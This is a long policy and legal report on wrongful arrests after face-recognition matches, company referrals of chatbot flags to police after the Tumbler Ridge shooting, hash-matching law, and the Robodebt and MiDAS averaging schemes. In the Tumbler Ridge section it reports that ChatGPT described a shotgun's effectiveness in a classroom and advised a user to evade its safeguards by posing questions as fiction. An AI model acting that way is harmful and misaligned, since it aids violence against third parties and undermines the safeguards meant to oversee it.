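In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, first one at a time and then all together. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. Her choice was based on having seen the man in the restaurant while she was working on the night of the incident, and she had not heard everything he said. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. Two days later an analyst reported that number-plate cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

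The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July the officer applied for a warrant, citing the 93% match and the manager's choice of the same man. The application left out the number-plate search, the manager's description of a regular customer, the distance to Dillon's home, his denial, his scar and the quality of the photographs. A judge signed the warrant the next day, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. Dillon spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

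The distance to Dillon's home was probably the most important omission. In the earlier example, a strict search followed by a line-up built around its result left a 68% chance that the candidate was the offender, or odds of 2.1 to 1. If 2% of the restaurant's regular customers live as far away as Dillon does, compared with 50% of the innocent people a statewide search might return, the distance divides those odds by 25, reducing the probability to about 8%. If the cameras would have recorded a visitor's car half the time, the number-plate search that found nothing halves the remaining odds, leaving about 4%. These inputs are guesses, but the officer already knew the distance and could have recognised its importance without a calculation.

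Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment, except to say that only the State Attorney's Office decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. Jacksonville's sheriff, whose office supplied the 93% figure, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face match as probable cause. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs Florida's shared face search system, said that results are never "matches" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to base probable cause on one.

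The Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy calling face search results "strictly investigative leads". But according to the complaint, the policy did not explain what further evidence officers needed, so the officer could treat the line-up as confirmation of the match. The prosecutor and the judge could not correct this if they knew only what was in his application.

### Other wrongful arrests

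Dillon is one of 15 people publicly known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after an incorrect face match, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In more than half of these cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs that included the software's candidate. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was also responsible for the arrest of Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man who spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children.

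According to the complaint, no case included meaningful independent corroboration. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had Angela Lipps arrested in July 2025 although she lived in Tennessee. She lived so far away that they should have checked where she was at the time of the crime. The arresting officers might not make that check when another force is in charge of the case. The deputy who arrested Dillon told him that it wasn't their investigation.

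Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. In the meantime, other police forces could not learn from the mistake, and Maryland's legislature passed its face recognition law before the public knew of her arrest.

The number of wrongful arrests is unknown because police usually hide their use of face recognition, as Laperruque points out. A person whose charges are dropped may never learn why officers suspected him, and someone with a weak alibi may plead guilty to a lesser charge. The known cases therefore probably over-represent people who could prove they were elsewhere and who found a lawyer or a reporter. These cases also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has counted the arrests that followed a face search.

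### State laws on face matches

At the end of 2024, seven states had laws against using a face match as the sole basis for an arrest, according to Laperruque: Alabama, Colorado, Maine, Maryland, Montana, Virginia and Washington. In Maine, a match alone is not probable cause to arrest or search someone, according to ACLU of Maine's *Maine facial recognition law*. Maryland's law, which took effect in October 2024, also allows results in court only to show probable cause or identity in connection with a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group.

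Later totals do not show whether the number of sole-basis rules has changed, because they do not count those rules separately. The Security Industry Association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) counted 13 states with laws specifically about face recognition in December 2025. A year earlier, Laperruque had counted 15 states with limits on police use, but his total includes New Jersey, whose rule comes from a court, so the two totals measure different things.

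A sole-basis rule would not have protected Dillon, because the warrant application cited a witness as well as the match. Laperruque objects that such a rule lets the match remain the main reason for an arrest, as long as police can add some other evidence. When California considered a sole-basis bill, the state's police chiefs supported it and ACLU California Action opposed it, according to the California Assembly. Biometric Update's *California bill on police use of facial recognition passes second reading* reports that the bill's critics included several men whom police had wrongly arrested. Committee amendments would have treated a violation as false arrest, with damages of up to $25,000, but officers could still have complied by holding a line-up.

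Montana and Utah require a warrant before police run most face searches. Laperruque supports the requirement because it prevents police from identifying peaceful protesters, and because a picture of someone committing a crime will usually justify a warrant. But evidence that an unknown person committed a crime does not show that the software will name the right person, so the warrant offers little protection against a false match.

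Since July 2025, Indiana police who identify a suspect by face recognition may not hold a line-up unless other evidence supports a belief that he committed the crime (Indiana Office of Court Services, *Eyewitness identification procedures*, 2025; Indiana Code, *Use of facial recognition technology*, 2025). This provision restricts the line-up itself, although Dillon's complaint describes Indiana as prohibiting an arrest based only on a match and a line-up. If police break the rules, another section of the Indiana Code lets the defendant use the breach to support a claim of mistaken identification, which may persuade a jury but comes too late to prevent an arrest.

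Congress has considered a national law. Under the text of one House bill, states and local governments that substantially fail to follow its rules would lose 15% of certain federal grants. The bill defines a candidate list as the top images that a system determines are the closest matches to the searched picture. A list made up entirely of innocent lookalikes would also fit that definition.

### The Detroit settlement

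Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, after a false face match and a photo line-up. He sued, alleging that a detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan sets out the terms, which the court can enforce for four years.

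Detroit officers may now request a face search only for a still image, and only in investigations of robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion. They may not make an arrest or request an arrest warrant based on a match and a line-up without "additional independent reliable evidence".

The settlement also prevents the force from relaxing its rules on photo line-ups for four years. Under those rules, officers may not:

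- hold a line-up because of a face match unless they first find an independent and reliable reason to do so;
- include a photograph that came from the face search;
- show the photographs to someone who was not an eyewitness, or show them other than one after another;
- let someone who knows which photograph is the suspect's run the line-up;
- tell the witness that face recognition produced the lead.

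Requiring an independent reason is the most useful of these rules. Replacing the photograph the software returned with another of the same man helps less, because an innocent lookalike still resembles the offender in the new one.

When the force requests a warrant for someone whose name came from the search, it must attach a report on that search. The report must state that a result will always be false if the offender has no photograph in the database. It must include the searched picture, with any enhancements, and describe the features that make the picture unreliable. It must also give the date of the matching photograph and the number of other photographs of that person in the database. That number could help a judge notice a weak lead. If the database holds six photographs of a man and the software ranked only one highly, the resemblance may come from that photograph's lighting or angle.

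A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Detroit police said that a policy they introduced after Williams's arrest already included three independent sign-offs. But in February 2023 the force wrongly arrested another person, Porcha Woodruff, after a false match and a line-up. Three reviewers can agree that two faces look alike without having any evidence that the person committed the crime.

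The settlement also required the force to audit arrests and arrest warrants that followed face searches from February 2017 to August 2023, and to notify prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. Other forces could do similar audits to find out how often they arrest people on a match alone, which they cannot learn by counting lawsuits.

### European rules for matches

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. Police could not use a list of probable burglars that software drew up from people's ages, debts and postcodes.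 A search for the face of a man filmed breaking into a house is different because it starts from a specific crime.

Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can exempt police from it. A second reviewer is more useful when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Dillon's complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners in simulated tasks. If each reviewer wrongly accepted 30% of lookalikes, and their errors were independent, both would accept 9%. If the same shadowy photographs misled both reviewers, the figure could be close to 30%.

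Article 26(10) covers face searches of recorded images. To search for someone already suspected or convicted of an offence, police need authorisation from a court or a suitable administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exception probably covers the most common case, identifying a stranger filmed by a shop camera. The article also forbids police from basing a decision that harms a person's legal position solely on the system's output, which leaves the same gap as the American sole-basis laws. Articles 14(5) and 26(10) will apply from December 2027.

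The CJEU set a more demanding standard in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022, C-817/19). An EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data to national units, whose software compares it with police databases and with criteria for identifying possible terrorism or serious crime. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. An official must review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it to the police. The official needs clear and objective criteria for deciding whether the match is correct and whether there are reasonable grounds to suspect the passenger. The unit must also keep records so that others can check the review.

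The Court noted that individual review had found that at least five in every six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The units could calculate this high false discovery rate only because people had checked the matches and recorded the results. The judgment also sets out what reviewers must establish, whereas a two-signature requirement specifies only the number of reviewers.

### The police case and the UK inspection

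Face recognition can help police catch dangerous people sooner. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifying someone took about 14 days without retrospective searches and typically minutes with them. It also describes the case of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. Police used camera images to arrest him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life in 2021.

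HMICFRS, the UK's policing inspectorate, gives further reasons in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which accompanied its November 2026 report. Forces can identify missing or dead people, and they have less need to publish pictures of unknown suspects. Publishing fewer pictures also protects innocent people, because a public appeal can lead neighbours to suspect a lookalike.

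These examples justify using a match to start an investigation, but faster identification helps only if the name is right. According to Biometric Update, the inspectorate found that forces generally "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from retrospective searches. Two forces each made over 25,000 search requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025), an entry in its directory of police practices, lists one force's use of the technology as "Untested".

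The inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that some investigators did not know that a facial recognition result was intelligence to follow up, not evidence. In a small number of cases, inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on a result and taken inappropriate action. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits better, but Biometric Update reports that less experienced ones are more likely to request searches.

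The Home Office published a survey of 779 users of the Police National Database. About a third did not know that a face recognition match falls short of the legal requirement for evidence of identification. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. The respondents made up only 13% of eligible users, so the true shares could be higher or lower. Even so, a rule that officers must corroborate every match is weak if many of them do not know what a match proves.

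Each police force should audit 1% of its search records. According to national figures quoted by the inspectors, two forces audited the correct number and ten audited more than required. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none. If these groups do not overlap, only 12 of 43 forces showed that they had audited enough records.

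The inspectors could not establish whether the known bias in the database's software had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Police and crime commissioners had earlier said that there was no evidence the bias had harmed anyone, but that this was "more by luck than design", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring because the records are so poor.

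Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, cites Alvi Choudhury's arrest as wrongful and says police held him for nine hours. The English necessity rule should make officers consider an interview by appointment instead, which would take an innocent man an hour or two and let him bring evidence of where he had been.

Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, agreed that searches provide leads and that investigators must carry out further checks. She said the council was already working to improve training, oversight and performance monitoring. The inspectorate's 16 recommendations include clear national standards, better training and, by the end of 2027, records of how effective the searches are.

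### A gun alert that reviewers had cancelled

A correct human review also fails if its result does not reach the people who act. In October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who had been holding a crisp packet. Armed police handcuffed and searched him and found no weapon.

The principal told families in a letter that the school system's safety department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no gun. Apparently without realising that the department had cancelled it, she contacted the school's police officer, who called the local station for support. Omnilert, which supplies the software, said its process had worked as intended because it had sent the image to people for checking.

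Omnilert's answer describes the review fairly, but the review was supposed to prevent an armed response to a false alarm. The alert went to the principal as well as the reviewers, so she could set off a police response whatever the reviewers decided. When it reached officers, the rejected computer alert had become a report from a school that a student might have a gun. American police can probably stop and search someone for weapons on such a report, and they have good reason to act quickly.

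A school could prevent this by letting only the reviewers pass an alert to police, and by sending any cancellation to everyone who saw the alert. It would also need a way to call for help if the reviewers did not answer within seconds. Police dispatchers could ask whether anybody had seen the gun in person, and tell the officers whether the report came from a witness or from software.

### Removing the match from the evidence

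A stricter alternative to the sole-basis rule would require enough evidence for an arrest without the match. This resembles the approach in *Franks*, where a court sets aside false statements and examines what is left. In Dillon's case, the manager's choice of his photograph would also have to be set aside, since police showed it to her only because of the match, and no evidence would be left to justify an arrest.

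The Detroit directive appears to adopt this test because it requires police to establish probable cause by methods "other than Facial Recognition". The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office also said that officers must find probable cause through independent means. But Detroit's later phrase, "additional independent reliable evidence", could allow police to count the match together with the other evidence. The two readings can lead to very different results.

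The table uses the earlier strict search, where 58% of candidates were the offender, and the earlier poor search, where 1.6% were. The other figures are invented.

| Evidence besides the match | Chance if guilty | Chance if an innocent lookalike | Probability of guilt, strict search | Probability of guilt, poor search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A witness picks him from a line-up built around the match | 75% | 50% | 68% | 2% |
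| He lives in the town where the crime happened | 60% | 2% | 98% | 32% |
| His phone was in the shop at the time | 90% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 93% |

A sole-basis rule would let police arrest someone on any row, even when the probability of guilt is 2%. If police had to disregard the match, the remaining evidence would be too weak for an arrest on any row. Thousands of people live in the town, and if 50 phones were in the shop, each owner has only a small chance of being the offender. This stricter rule would block an arrest even when the combined evidence makes guilt 99.9% likely. *Gates* allowed police to combine a tip with other evidence for this reason.

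An officer who does not know how often the force's matches are wrong should assume the search was poor. On that assumption, the line-up is almost worthless as evidence and the suspect living in the town is not enough for an arrest, but the phone record is still strong evidence. A court could reach a similar result without arithmetic by asking how likely police would have been to find the same supporting evidence against an innocent person with a similar face.

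This approach works only if police report every check they made. If they look into 20 independent details of an innocent man's life, and each has a 2% chance of seeming to link him to the crime, there is a 33% chance that at least one will. An application that mentions only that detail would look convincing. Dillon's number-plate search, for example, should have counted in his favour.

Until police forces record their errors and disclose their failed checks, the safer rule is to require enough evidence for an arrest without counting the match. This rule will sometimes delay a justified arrest while police look for more evidence. An exception for immediate danger could cover the most urgent cases, provided that officers had evidence of the danger besides the match.

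The same rule would cause more trouble for searches. American police generally need a warrant, and therefore probable cause, to get a person's past phone locations from his carrier. If they could not rely on the match at all, they might never get the record that would confirm the match or clear him. They can still ask him for the record. Dillon offered to cooperate in December 2023, eight months before his arrest. An officer could have asked him then for phone records or dated photographs from the night of 2 November.

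## When a company should report an automated flag to the police

In the arrests described so far, police had run the search themselves or had already received the alert. But when software finds signs of danger in a private conversation, a company decides whether to tell the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at the secondary school, then shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

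OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the company's decision in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". The company discovered that the user had opened a second account, which its checks for returning users had missed, only after the police named her as the killer.

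OpenAI has also confirmed that it considered alerting the police at the time, and that its threshold for doing so was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting them.

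What happened inside the company is less certain. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the account, whose user had described gun violence over several days, and that some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. British Columbia goes further in a lawsuit filed in California in September, alleging that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leaders refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested that claim, and Altman's apology did not mention such a recommendation (The Next Web, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police*, 2026).

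The conversations are not public. Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised the user to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). If those exchanges came from the second account, the reviewers in June 2025 could not have seen them. OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat records. It has also asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Brandon Sun's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Until the records are public, nobody outside the investigation can judge whether the reviewers misapplied the old threshold or the threshold was too high.

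### The revised rule

OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will refer the case to the police. A threat to shoot a manager on Friday with an uncle's rifle includes all three, but someone who spends four evenings asking how school gunmen prepared may be dangerous without mentioning any of them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it found it today.

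OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that lead to a referral. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

O'Leary wrote her letter 16 days after the attack and dated the work with these experts to "several months" earlier, so the revision may have begun before the attack. If so, OpenAI could have applied its new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A ban is a poor substitute for a referral because it leaves a dangerous person free to act and gives them a reason to continue where the company cannot recognise them.

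OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to charges or turned out to be false alarms, so the number doesn't show what effect the new rule had. OpenAI plans to publish its first safety report in early 2027 but has not promised to include error rates.

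One referral led to a conviction in Florida. In March, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, recorded the places she often visited and claimed to have bought guns. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted local police. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*), although his lawyer said he had never owned a gun. He had named a target, a means and a time, so his case would probably have met the stricter rule too.

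In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed on chats in which he allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer says his client is innocent and that investigators received only the client's side of the conversation. This is a serious objection because a violent sentence reads differently if ChatGPT has just proposed writing a crime story. A company that refers a user to the police should therefore send the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies.

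### A hypothetical year of flags

Few people intend serious violence, and most conversations that mention violence involve fiction, news, anger or distress. In a hypothetical example, software flags 100,000 accounts in a year, and 100 of them belong to people who intend to attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 30 of those 100 people and 0.2% of everyone else flagged. Under a looser rule, they refer 60 and 2%.

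| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| People with real intent referred | 30 | 60 |
| Other people referred | 200 | 2,000 |
| Share of referrals that are wrong | 87% | 97% |

Under the looser rule, the company reports 30 more dangerous people and 1,800 more harmless ones, or 60 harmless people for each dangerous one. By the earlier formula, these extra reports are worthwhile only if failing to report a dangerous person is more than 60 times as bad as reporting a harmless one.

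Some people who intend violence never act, and police cannot stop all of those who do. If a referral prevents an attack in one of every five real cases, the extra referrals prevent six attacks, with 300 harmless people reported for each attack prevented. Preventing one attack might justify 300 short conversations with a police officer, but 300 detentions as long as the Brazilian farmer's would be much harder to defend, because they would total 44 years in custody.

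A looser rule can also make police less effective. Suppose they have time to investigate only 500 referrals properly. Under the strict rule, they can investigate all 230 and reach all 30 dangerous people among them. Under the looser rule, if they choose 500 of the 2,060 at random, they reach about 15. A company could reduce this problem by ranking its referrals and giving its reasons for each, but the police would then depend on its ranking.

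### Judging a rule by one known outcome

The public knows about the Tumbler Ridge account because its user killed eight people. It does not know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025, or what their users did afterwards. If OpenAI banned 500 such people and one of them attacked somebody, a rule requiring the company to report them all would have led it to report the attacker and 499 others, and a fair judgement of the rule has to count all 500 reports.

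The company's statement that it would now refer her account has the same weakness, because the people who made it knew what she had done. OpenAI could test the statement by removing identifying details from her June 2025 conversations, mixing them with similar ones from users who harmed nobody, and having reviewers apply the new rule without knowing which are which. If the reviewers refer nearly everything, the rule is too loose to be much use.

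OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots and cites two news reports, but it chose those examples itself, so they cannot show how often its referrals are right.

A report might not have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy", but Bruno (2026), who supports stronger duties for AI companies, warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* against assuming that a report would certainly have worked. The Independent notes that police had already had contact with the killer over her mental health on previous occasions. Officers might have taken a report more seriously because they knew her, or they might have treated it as another episode that did not justify force.

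In 1969 a student in California told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted campus police, who questioned the student and let him go because he seemed rational. He killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may require warning the victim as well as the police. That duty is easier to apply when the patient has an identifiable target. A chatbot company that reports users without requiring an identifiable target may have nobody to warn except the police.

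### Privacy, help and the people in danger

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone they know. Someone with obsessive thoughts about hurting her baby may be horrified by them and very unlikely to act, but a description of those thoughts can look like a confession. If she expects a police visit, she may keep silent and miss a chance to be referred to a doctor. People who intend violence can also learn to keep silent, so the company would lose some of the warnings its rule relies on.

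Referrals also let police read conversations that they might otherwise need a court's permission to see. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the following three months. If most of those included some of the conversation, the figures suggest that OpenAI now volunteers chats to the authorities more often than the authorities request them.

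The victims' case for reporting is that they cannot protect themselves from a danger only the company knows about. The children at Tumbler Ridge never agreed to a trade-off between their safety and another person's privacy. Police may also have information that makes an ambiguous conversation much more worrying, such as a recent gun purchase or an earlier threat, but they cannot connect the two while the company waits for strong evidence. Reporting someone is a less serious step than arresting him, so it should require less evidence.

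The last argument is persuasive only if police treat the report as a reason to make enquiries. A company cannot guarantee that, but it can state in the report what it does not know, such as whether the user owns a weapon or was writing fiction. It could also ask the police for the outcome of each referral and use the answers to adjust its threshold for reporting.

Some users need help more than they need a police visit. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation with someone who is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These measures do less harm to an innocent user than a police referral, but an alert could put a teenager at risk if the violence he describes is a parent's.

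### Duties to report threats

OpenAI adopted its referral rule voluntarily and can change it. US federal law allows, but does not generally oblige, a company to give police the content of messages if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. Meta's published rules commit it to work with law enforcement when it believes there is a "genuine risk of physical harm", a phrase that does not include imminence.

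EU law is stricter. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, such as social networks, to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as those already committed. It applies less clearly to a private conversation with a chatbot than to a public post. The article does not require companies to search for threats.

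The Canadian government's proposed Bill C-34 was still before Parliament in October, when Department of Justice Canada published *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on how the bill affects constitutional rights. According to BDP's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, when users express an intent to harm, chatbot companies would have to direct them to crisis services. The companies would also have to file a safety plan that discloses any criteria they have for alerting the police about a risk of death or serious injury, but the bill would not require them to report such a risk to the police.

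The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will take the disclosure rule as encouragement to hand over sensitive chats. This is plausible because a company with no criteria would look negligent after an attack. But Bruno is right that the public cannot tell whether a secret threshold works. Companies could publish the general test and the numbers of referrals and false alarms but show the detailed warning signs only to the regulator, so that dangerous users do not learn which phrases to avoid.

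A separate Canadian bill would make it easier for police and intelligence agents to obtain data from electronic services, in some cases without a warrant. The House of Commons had approved it by late November, when the Senate proposed amendments, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026). The bill would help police investigate someone they already suspect, but they would still depend on the company to tell them about people they don't know about.

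### Known images and new ones

Federal law requires American companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. Companies don't have to search for this material. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 for every referral over violence, based on the third-quarter rate of those referrals.

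A reporting duty suits these images better than violent messages because possessing such an image is usually a crime in itself, and the file is direct evidence of it. A violent message is only a clue to what its writer may do later.

Software can also compare an image with known abuse images that people have already examined. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the file, and looks for the same code in a database. Two different files almost never share a standard cryptographic hash. Other methods, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can recognise a picture after someone has resized or slightly altered it, but are more likely to produce a false match. Both methods depend on a person having classified the original image correctly.

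A classifier instead estimates whether a new picture shows abuse, using patterns it has learned from other pictures. Unlike matching, it can find a child whose abuse nobody has discovered. But nobody has examined the picture before, and its meaning may depend on facts it doesn't show. A company can't judge whether a new conversation is serious by checking it against a database of known threats, so flags for violence usually have the weaknesses of a classifier.

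Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in 2022 on a classifier's error. In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him, and he lost his email, photographs and phone number. Police obtained warrants for his data and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

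Google said its staff review such images before making a report, so a person probably looked at the father's pictures. A reviewer who saw only the pictures would not have known about the nurse's request. Google could have asked the father for an explanation before closing the account permanently, though warning a real abuser might give him time to destroy evidence. That risk no longer applied once the police had cleared the father.

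### Opening a file that no employee has viewed

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government's searches, not a private company's. If a company has searched something, police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not search more than the company did. American appeals courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as a search of a file's contents when no employee has opened the file.

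In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), Microsoft's software matched a man's uploaded files to known abuse images, and a detective opened the files without a warrant. The Fifth Circuit allowed this because looking at the files merely confirmed what the match had already indicated. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that a reliable match made police virtually certain of what they would find. Miller had not challenged the finding that Google's matching was reliable.

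The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google had reported four email attachments with only a general label for the type of abuse. An agent opened them and used what he saw to apply for warrants. The court held that he needed a warrant to open them because he had gone further than Google. He learned exactly what the pictures showed, and nobody at Google had looked at Wilson's files. A California appeals court had upheld the same search in Wilson's state prosecution a year earlier. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth that police needed a warrant but allowed the evidence because officers had acted in good faith.

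The Ninth and Second Circuits' rule slows police down, but a match to a known image will often justify a warrant. A company can also avoid the dispute by having an employee look first, but this exposes more staff to abuse images. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits' reasoning is much weaker when a classifier flags an image, because nobody has seen that image or an earlier copy of it, so police cannot be virtually certain what it shows.

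Violence referrals from OpenAI should raise this problem less often, because its staff read a flagged conversation before the company refers it. Police who then read the same conversation are repeating what the staff did. To read the rest of the user's chats, which may show that he was writing a novel, police will usually need a warrant or his permission.

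## Benefit debts and prosecutions based on computer output

The alerts described so far mostly started an investigation or a request for a warrant. But in Australia, Michigan and Britain, public bodies treated computer output as proof of a debt, fraud or theft that the accused person then had to disprove. The software was mostly simple. It divided totals, matched records and kept accounts, and machine learning played little or no part in its mistakes.

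### Robodebt and income averaging

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later called Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The department spread those figures evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what she had declared.

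Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If her benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 (invented figures), she appears to have been overpaid A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 in total, although she owes nothing.

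Students were especially exposed to errors from income averaging because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging would make a student who worked full time until January and started a course in February appear to have earned wages throughout the first months of the course.

In the invented benefits office, the gap between the £600 declared and the £1,200 recorded was some evidence of hidden income because both figures covered March. Averaging could produce a gap even when the tax record and the claimant's declarations were both correct.

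The recipient then had to explain the gap. If she did not, the department decided that she owed the money, which it could take from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11, according to a summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, so she might have needed payslips from a job she had left years earlier, even though the department could have asked her employer for them.

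Average income could not legally establish a debt by itself because the rules for calculating benefits required actual fortnightly income. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a Federal Court of Australia judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

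Officials were warned of the defect before the scheme began. The judgment quotes the Royal Commission's finding that government lawyers raised doubts about averaging in late 2014, and that a paper given to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would assess income the same way as before. An administrative tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases. The government did not appeal but kept using averaging, and each ruling helped only the person who had brought the case.

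The royal commission on Robodebt reported in July 2023. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes its central finding, that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The people suing the government had settled in 2021 for A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest. The commission published thousands of documents that they had not seen when they settled. Those documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

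In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for it, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts Robodebt's total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

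### MiDAS and the unanswered questionnaires

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' reports. It could also spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter. As in Robodebt, this averaging could make people appear to have hidden earnings, for example if they worked in January and claimed in March.

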